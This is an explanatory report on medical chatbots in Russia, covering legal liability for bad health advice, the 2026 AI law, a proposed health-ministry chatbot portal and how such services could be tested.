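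A Canadian case shows that companies can't always avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved passengers, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind Russian courts, and an airline's fares are easier to check than a diagnosis. But the tribunal's reasoning would also fit a clinic whose website chatbot gives patients false information.

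A developer could be liable in some cases, so Agiev's statement is too broad as a description of the law. It may still be about right as a prediction of what happens to most users.

### Whom could the Altai patient sue?

The woman who refused cancer surgery after talking to a neural network could in theory sue the developer or the hospital, but either case would be difficult.

To win against the developer, she would first need a copy of the conversation. She might be able to show a defect if the chatbot had told her that a malignant tumour didn't need surgery, but she would have no case if it had accurately listed the risks of the operation, even if she misjudged them. She would also have to show that she would have agreed to the operation without the chatbot's answer. The developer would point out that she chose to believe a chatbot over doctors who had examined her and recommended surgery.

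She would then have to prove that refusing made her worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 100 patients with her tumour die within five years if surgeons operate at once, and 50 die if they operate six months later. The delay would account for 20 of the 50 deaths, or 40%, so if she died after such a delay, she would more likely than not have died even with prompt surgery. Russia's Supreme Court has accepted in cases against hospitals that an indirect link between poor care and a death can justify compensation for moral harm. Her family could try to apply the same reasoning to a chatbot, but its developer, unlike a hospital, has no duty to treat patients.

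If the developer were liable, the court could reduce the compensation because of the user's own gross negligence. But the Civil Code doesn't let the court refuse compensation entirely on that ground if the user's health was harmed.

The claim against the hospital would depend on what the doctors told her. 323-FZ requires them to explain the possible consequences of refusing treatment in a form the patient can understand, and she has to confirm her refusal in writing. If they did this, they had to respect her decision, because doctors can override an adult's refusal only in a few cases, such as some severe mental disorders and diseases that endanger other people. If nobody explained that the tumour could spread, she might have a good claim, and it wouldn't matter whether a chatbot or a relative gave her the idea of refusing.

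The woman broke no law by refusing the operation. She can still change her mind and ask for it, though by then it may be less likely to cure her. That option is worth more to her than any of these claims, and a doctor is more likely to persuade her by asking what the chatbot said than by only calling it foolish.

### What does the new AI law change?

Russia now has a general AI law, but it does little for someone harmed by medical advice. CNews reported that the State Duma passed it in all three readings within two days. The Duma adopted it on 8 July and the upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Vesti. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the signed text appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July. Most of the law took effect on 1 September, and other provisions will follow on 1 March 2027.

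The law covers large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law excludes highly specialised AI and computer vision, so it doesn't apply to many programs that read medical scans, which are regulated as medical devices instead. General chatbots are usually subject to the AI law but not to the medical device rules, and the AI law sets no medical standards for them.

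| Subject | What the law provides | Effect on a health question asked at home |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | No special rules | The Civil Code and consumer law apply |
| Labelling | People may label audio and visual material made with AI | None, because the answers are mostly text |
| High-risk uses | Special categories depend on who develops a model and from what, not on the danger of its use | No medical test for chatbots |
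| Foreign models | No general ban, but the government may require Russian models in certain cases | People can go on using foreign chatbots |

An earlier draft went further, with provisions on liability, a category of "trusted" models and a ban on cross-border AI services, according to Denuo. The president's council on civil law objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported in June that the drafters had left responsibility for AI's results to later subordinate acts. Such acts can change little about compensation, because a government decree can't override the Civil Code.

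Most of the specific duties apply to developers seeking "sovereign" or "national" status for their models, which brings state support. Rossiyskaya Gazeta explains that a national model may include open foreign components, while a sovereign one may not. Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", but a model that meets these requirements could still give a wrong diagnosis, such as mistaking a heart attack for gastritis.

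The developers of these models must also keep them secure, set rules for operating them and maintain technical documentation. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) describes this documentation as sufficient to assess whether the model is safe to use, but Denuo describes it as sufficient to assess information security. If Denuo's narrower reading is right, a developer could meet the requirement without any evidence about medical errors. The law also requires companies that offer large models to tell users who owns the rights to what they create with them. Neither law firm lists a duty to warn users that an answer may be wrong.

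From March 2027, the government will be able to require the use of Russian models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko say this power is meant mainly for state information systems, though the government could draw up a longer list. If that list included clinics' systems, doctors might have to give up some foreign models. Information systems whose models already exist or are in use by 1 March 2027 would have until September 2032 to comply, provided they process and store their data in Russia. The requirement would not stop patients from using DeepSeek on their phones.

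The amendments that followed mostly concern other problems. CNews reported in August that a working group of the president's civil law council had proposed requiring users to label images, audio and video they create with AI, but had not yet set a penalty. RIA Novosti reported the same day that Communist deputies had introduced a bill requiring companies that provide access to large models to do the labelling. In November the council discussed how developers may use copyrighted works for training, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper. Pavel Krasheninnikov, the council's co-chairman, had said in the summer that the AI law was only a beginning, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that copyright would be the working group's first concern.

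Parliament can still pass special rules for medicine, even though the AI bill's first-reading text didn't list health care among the fields where other laws or presidential acts could set special rules for large models. The list included defence, road safety and the diplomatic service, the Moskva news agency reported. Russia has already regulated liability in one narrow area. Since January 2025, companies that test AI under an experimental legal regime have had to insure themselves against harm the AI causes.

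### From the clinic to the home

Murashko and the academician Oleg Yanushevich both support wider use of AI in medicine, and both assume that a doctor will check it. Murashko said in December that AI improves the quality of diagnosis by 20% or more, Vedomosti reported. The effect on patients depends on how quality is measured. A 20% improvement could mean that doctors find 90 of 100 tumours with AI instead of 75 without it, or that they raise 20% fewer false alarms.

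Yanushevich, the rector of the Russian University of Medicine, told Argumenty i Fakty that AI can point out signs of disease a doctor has missed and provide further arguments when a diagnosis is in doubt. His university and Bauman University, a technical university in Moscow, are developing a camera to detect mouth cancer. According to RT, he insists that a doctor should decide on the diagnosis, the treatment and any referral to another specialist.

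People who use a chatbot instead of a doctor diagnose themselves, choose their own medicine and decide whether they need a specialist. A hospital can order its staff to check every AI result and fire employees who don't. The state has no comparable power over people at home, and few people would want it to punish patients for misunderstanding their symptoms. Rules for home use would therefore have to apply to the companies that provide chatbots.

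According to Regions.ru, Kirill Rodin of VTsIOM thinks some fields may need special rules and certification, with state bodies in charge. He singled out health as an especially dangerous use of AI, and contrasted people who buy medicines on a chatbot's advice with doctors, who can assess its answers professionally. He gave no details of how certification would work.

If the state certified only specialised health assistants, certification would not cover many of the health questions people ask general assistants such as Alice. If it required certification for every chatbot that answers a medical question, foreign companies without Russian offices could ignore the requirement, and Russian ones might stop answering such questions. Users would then get fewer dangerous answers, but they would also lose many harmless explanations, such as what ferritin is. Some would switch to a foreign chatbot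 through a VPN.

A narrower requirement would be easier to enforce. The regulator could write several hundred messages in the words patients use, describing emergencies such as a heart attack, a worsening asthma attack or thoughts of suicide, and send them to the main Russian chatbots after every major update. It could then publish how often each chatbot failed to tell the person to get urgent help. The Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health showed that even a small set of written cases can reveal such failures. This test would catch some of the mistakes that can kill someone before they reach a doctor, though it wouldn't establish whether a chatbot can diagnose an ulcer.

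## What would a health ministry chatbot change?

A health ministry chatbot could keep Russians' medical questions in Russia and let people book a free appointment from the same screen. It wouldn't create new appointments, and users would leave out as much information as they do now unless it asked them good questions. There is little sign that anyone is building it. News reports on United Russia's election programme don't mention such a portal, and in the following months the health ministry mostly promoted AI for doctors.

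### The proposal

Oseevsky described the portal in only a few sentences, which Prime quoted. It would use a language model trained specifically for medicine on a large volume of medical data. He thought specialists in AI and infrastructure could build it with doctors and base it at the health ministry. People would use it to get quick answers to simple questions.

A portal for "simple" questions would still have to recognise dangerous ones. "What is ferritin?" and "Why does my chest hurt?" are both short, but a wrong answer to the second can kill someone. In his quoted remarks, Oseevsky doesn't say whether the portal would respond to a dangerous question by suggesting an illness, telling the person to call an ambulance or refusing to answer.

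Rostelecom could profit from the project. It works on Gosuslugi and owns RT MIS, whose software many regions use for their clinics' records. It also belongs to the Big Data Association, whose members had requested permission to use personal data for AI without people's consent. A model that needs a large volume of medical data would give them an obvious use for that permission.

The market is already big enough to attract competitors. K-Sky's *The Russian Market for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) counts more than 70 specialised developers. It puts the market's potential size at 64.4 billion roubles (about $770 million) in 2025 and forecasts 121 billion by 2030. These figures are probably generous, because K-Sky sells medical AI itself and the estimates are of potential rather than actual sales.

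Rostelecom's interest in the portal is a good reason for the ministry to hold an open tender and have someone other than the contractor test the finished portal. The portal may still be a good idea, and few Russian companies have as much experience as Rostelecom in running public services for millions of people.

### What happened next?

Three days after the meeting, Badma Bashankaev proposed a different plan, a federal programme of AI assistants for diagnosis and regular follow-up of patients, Vesti reported. Bashankaev, first deputy chairman of the Duma's health committee, was coordinating the health part of the people's programme. He said AI should help doctors, not replace them. He also wanted a single digital environment for patients. According to the online newspaper Vek, the idea was to extend Moscow's use of AI in health care to the whole country.

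United Russia's congress unanimously adopted the people's programme on 22 August. RIA Novosti's *United Russia's People's Programme to Include 527 Decisions* (2026) reports that 134 of the decisions in the draft came under "Technologies for People", more than in any other section. Vesti lists Russian AI and digital platforms among the contents, and Pskov News Feed adds modern medicine and building and renovating hospitals. Neither outlet mentions a chatbot for patients' questions.

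A short news story can cover only a few of the 527 decisions, so the portal's absence from it is weak evidence that the party dropped the idea. If the portal is among the 527, it is only a party's promise for the years up to 2031, and the government would still have to fund it and appoint someone to build it.

Health minister Mikhail Murashko told RIA Novosti on the day of the congress that the programme dealt with the most important health problems, and named the protection of mothers and children, chronic diseases and family health. He didn't mention AI in the quoted comment.

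He has usually talked about AI as a tool for doctors. In June he announced extra funding in 2026 for AI that searches patients' records and alerts doctors to risks, according to Govorit Moskva. In October he said that AI was processing patients' digital profiles as well as medical images, RIA Novosti reported. In November he compared AI to a nervous system and said it should help health care act in advance, the same agency reported. None of these reports gives a budget, a contractor or a launch date for a patients' portal.

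The ministry has a good reason to begin with AI tools for doctors, because it is easier to measure whether those tools work. Konstantin Krupin, the forensic medicine specialist, told RT that one radiologist with AI finds 8.4% more breast cancers than two radiologists reading the same scans without it. Murashko told Vesti that AI almost doubles the detection of breast abnormalities. The two figures can't be compared directly, since many abnormalities are not cancer and outperforming two radiologists is harder than outperforming one. In both cases, a doctor looks at the scan, and later tests can show whether the AI was right.

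It is less clear that doctors want AI assistants to talk to. Murashko told Vesti in late November that demand for more AI in the health system was high. Less than two weeks later, Kommersant wrote that the ministry expected doctors to use AI assistants more, but that doctors were showing no noticeable interest in them. Doctors who already use a general chatbot may see no need for a second one.

A proposed single digital health profile, meant to connect prevention, treatment and follow-up, could eventually help a portal. FederalPress reported on 1 December that the profile is part of a national strategy for digital platforms up to 2036, which the government is expected to approve in early 2027. A chatbot with access to the profile could find that a man with stomach pain takes ibuprofen, even if he forgot to mention it.

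### Russian services that do part of the job

SberZdorovye's assistant comes closest to what Oseevsky described. SberZdorovye also sells video consultations and books clinic appointments, so a user can go from the chatbot to a doctor through the same company. The company earns money when that happens, which may make the assistant usefully cautious but could also lead people to pay for appointments they don't need.

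The assistant's high score on journal cases doesn't show whether its users get the right care. To find out, SberZdorovye could compare the assistant's suggestions with the diagnoses its own doctors made in the consultations that followed, and publish the results, though this would leave out users who closed the app and stayed at home.

Yandex has built a separate medical assistant for doctors. CNews reported that Yandex opened a test version to all medical staff in August, when previously only doctors at partner clinics could use it. According to the health site Medportal, a doctor needs only an internet connection and an ordinary Yandex account. If Yandex doesn't check users' qualifications, patients can probably use it too, and they would get answers written for someone who can examine the patient.

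RT reported in July that some clinics have assistants that assess patients' conditions from their complaints and help with booking. Moscow clinics have used a chatbot to collect complaints before GP appointments. RT also mentions services that give a preliminary assessment from a photo of a person's veins or a skin growth. People can book free appointments through Gosuslugi, but they have to decide for themselves which doctor they need.

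Since Oseevsky spoke, the health ministry has supported one chatbot for the public, *Slimming for Health*, which launched on 20 October and gives advice on food, sleep and exercise. Sechenov University in Moscow and a national research centre for preventive medicine provided the medical content, and Sber provided GigaChat. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that the service is free and available in an app or in the Russian messenger MAX. Another article in the newspaper says the service is needed because doctors in ordinary clinics have no time to work with each patient in detail.

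A new user answers questions about their health and habits, and the assistant draws up a plan that takes chronic illnesses into account. The user can record meals by photo or voice and upload data from a fitness tracker. According to the trade news site ComNews, the assistant doesn't diagnose, and it advises people to see a doctor if something needs medical attention.

The makers have published little evidence of how well the assistant works. GigaChat passed exams in 11 fields, from dietetics to oncology, but ComNews does not report its scores. Experts from the two institutions behind the assistant judged the answers. Oksana Drapkina, who heads the research centre, said that five healthy habits together lower the risk of death by 39%. That figure applies to people who have the habits, and it is not yet known how many users will adopt them.

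An independent test could start with the users who most need a doctor. Losing weight quickly without trying can be a sign of cancer or diabetes, but in a slimming app it may look like success. Researchers could enter the diary of someone who loses eight kilograms in two months while eating normally and check how soon the assistant recommends an appointment.

| Service | Main users | Does it suggest an illness? | Route to a doctor |
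|---|---|---|---|
| SberZdorovye's assistant | Public | Yes | Paid consultations from the same company |
| Yandex's medical assistant | Medical staff | The doctor makes the diagnosis | The user is already a doctor or a colleague |
| Slimming for Health | Public | No | Advice to see a doctor |
| Gosuslugi | Public | No | Free appointments |
| Oseevsky's portal | Public | Undecided | Undecided |

A portal that could assess symptoms and then book a free appointment would combine two things that SberZdorovye and Gosuslugi offer separately.

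### Data for training

The ministry already runs a state health information system, which Government Decree No. 140 of 2022 regulates. Clinics send electronic documents to it, so it is the obvious source of the large volume of data Oseevsky mentioned. The developers would need clear legal permission to train a model on those records and a way to hide patients' identities.

Patients can still be identified after their names are deleted from the records. In a district of 20,000 people, a rare disease and a year of birth may identify a single patient, and doctors' notes often mention relatives or workplaces. The ministry could reduce the risk by keeping the records on its own computers and letting the developers train the model there. The developers would take away only the finished model, after checking that it doesn't repeat passages from the notes.

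Krupin told RT that a reliable neural network needs complete and scientifically sound clinical data in a form suitable for machine learning. Ordinary records often fall short because they contain wrong diagnoses, which a model would learn along with the right ones, and because they are written in doctors' language. A doctor may write "epigastric pain, two weeks, takes NSAIDs" about a patient who would type "my stomach burns" to a chatbot.

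The most useful data for a patients' portal would pair patients' own descriptions of their symptoms with the diagnoses that doctors eventually confirmed. Clinics that collect complaints by chatbot before appointments are well placed to produce such pairs. A model might learn more about how Russians describe illness from a few hundred thousand of these pairs than from many millions of ordinary records.

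### From the chat to a doctor

For urgent problems, the portal should ask about danger signs before it discusses possible causes. If the answers suggest a heart attack or a stroke, it should stop asking questions and show a button that calls an ambulance. In the many cases that are less clear, a nurse or paramedic could phone the user.

This would take staff, but probably not an impossible number. Suppose 12 million people, half of the lower estimate of Russians who ask AI about their health, used the portal five times a year. They would have 60 million conversations. If 2% of those needed a call, staff would make about 3,300 calls a day. At ten minutes each, the calls would take 550 hours a day, which would require roughly 90 people spending six hours each on the phone. Covering night shifts, holidays and busy periods would take more people, and the state would have to hire them while clinics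 are short of nurses too.

For less urgent problems, the portal could show the next free appointment at the user's clinic. If the user agrees, it should also send the doctor a summary of the conversation, as AMIE did in Boston. The doctor could then correct anything the chatbot got wrong.

### Testing and responsibility

After the Oxford experiment, the ministry would find it hard to justify launching the portal without testing it on ordinary people. It could randomly assign several thousand patients with new complaints to the portal, to Alice or to whatever they normally use. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in would then judge whether the patient had sought the right care in time.

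Emergencies need a separate test because they are rare among ordinary complaints. If 300 people act out emergencies and the portal sends all of them for urgent help, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be about 5%. Testers would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that the portal fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.

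If the portal named illnesses, the ministry would probably have to register it as a medical device. Roszdravnadzor, which registers medical devices, is subordinate to the health ministry, so it would be judging its superior's product. Publishing all the test results, including failures, would make it harder to approve a weak system quietly.

Before anyone uses the portal, the government should also name one organisation responsible for its errors. Otherwise the ministry could blame the contractor, the contractor could blame the company that supplied the model, and all three could point to a warning on the screen. A decree could require the operator to investigate complaints and pay for harm caused by dangerous advice, even though the service is free. The operator would need to keep conversations long enough to investigate complaints, which would make the service a little less private.

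### Which problems would remain?

The portal would address Oseevsky's main worry, foreign data storage, but only for people who chose it over foreign services such as DeepSeek. Many questions already stay in Russia because people ask Alice, whose tens of millions of users a new state service would have to win over.

A health ministry chatbot could fill in some of what users leave out by interviewing them, as Google's chatbots did, and by checking their medical records for medicines and earlier diagnoses. But the records wouldn't include new symptoms, such as pain from the night before, and a frightened user can still misunderstand a question. Users would also still have to decide what to do with the answer.

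The portal would not change the number of doctors, and it might lengthen queues. In the example with 60 million conversations, suppose one in 20 led to an extra GP visit, or 3 million a year. A GP who sees 25 patients on each of 220 working days handles 5,500 visits, so the extra ones would occupy about 545 GPs. If another one in 20 conversations replaced an unnecessary visit, the total number of visits would stay the same. Some of the extra visits would be worthwhile, for instance if they led to an earlier cancer diagnosis.

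People who distrust the state would have less reason to use a ministry chatbot than a commercial one. A 2023 law lets the army send draft notices through Gosuslugi, so a man who wants to know how a bad back affects his fitness for service is unlikely to ask on a portal that uses the same account. The ministry could let people ask without logging in and require an account only for booking, but its chatbot then couldn't use the medical records of the people most worried about privacy.

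### The British example

England already has a similar public service, NHS 111 online. It asks fixed questions about a person's symptoms, starting with signs of an emergency, and then recommends anything from self-care to an ambulance. Sometimes it arranges for a nurse to call back. It mainly determines how urgently people need care and where they should get it, so it can be useful without naming an illness.

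Fixed questions are easier to check than a language model because experts can follow each path from the first answer to the final advice. But NHS 111 online, which uses fixed questions, missed an emergency in Brown's small test. A Russian portal could use fixed questions for danger signs and a language model for the rest of the conversation.

British evidence gives less support to the hope that a portal would reduce doctors' workload. In *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 Telephone Service and Urgent Care System* (2021), Janette Turner and colleagues at the University of Sheffield found little evidence that the online service had reduced calls to the telephone line. Some people who used the website might otherwise not have called anyone. A Russian portal could attract similar users, particularly among the many people who normally wait to see whether a symptom passes.

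### Should Russia leave this to general chatbots?

The best argument for leaving the field to general chatbots is that they improve quickly. By the time a ministry had held a tender and trained, tested and registered a model, competitors might have released several better ones. Training a model specially for medicine doesn't guarantee an advantage either. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 90.2% of questions in the style of American medical exams, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a Google model trained further for medicine.

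GPT-4 needed no extra medical training to do this. The researchers gave it worked examples similar to each question and combined several of its answers. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had an interest in the result. Exam questions also contain the details that patients leave out. Even so, the comparison counts against Oseevsky's assumption that the portal must begin with a specially trained model.

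The portal's developers could take a good existing model and have it search the ministry's clinical guidelines before answering. DR. INFO, which works in a similar way, did well on HealthBench. When a guideline changes, the developers can replace the document without retraining the model.

The new AI law may limit the choice to Russian models, whose medical accuracy is still largely unknown. Before training a new model, the ministry should compare several existing ones on the same Russian patients' questions, because the comparison would cost far less.

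Supporters of a state service can also reply that patients need more than accuracy. ChatGPT may explain a blood test better than a Russian model, but it can't book a free appointment in Saratov or tell the GP there what the patient reported. The ministry could provide these connections without building its own chatbot. It could let Alice and SberZdorovye's assistant offer free appointments through Gosuslugi, provided they pass a public test on emergencies and don't use the booking data for training or advertising.
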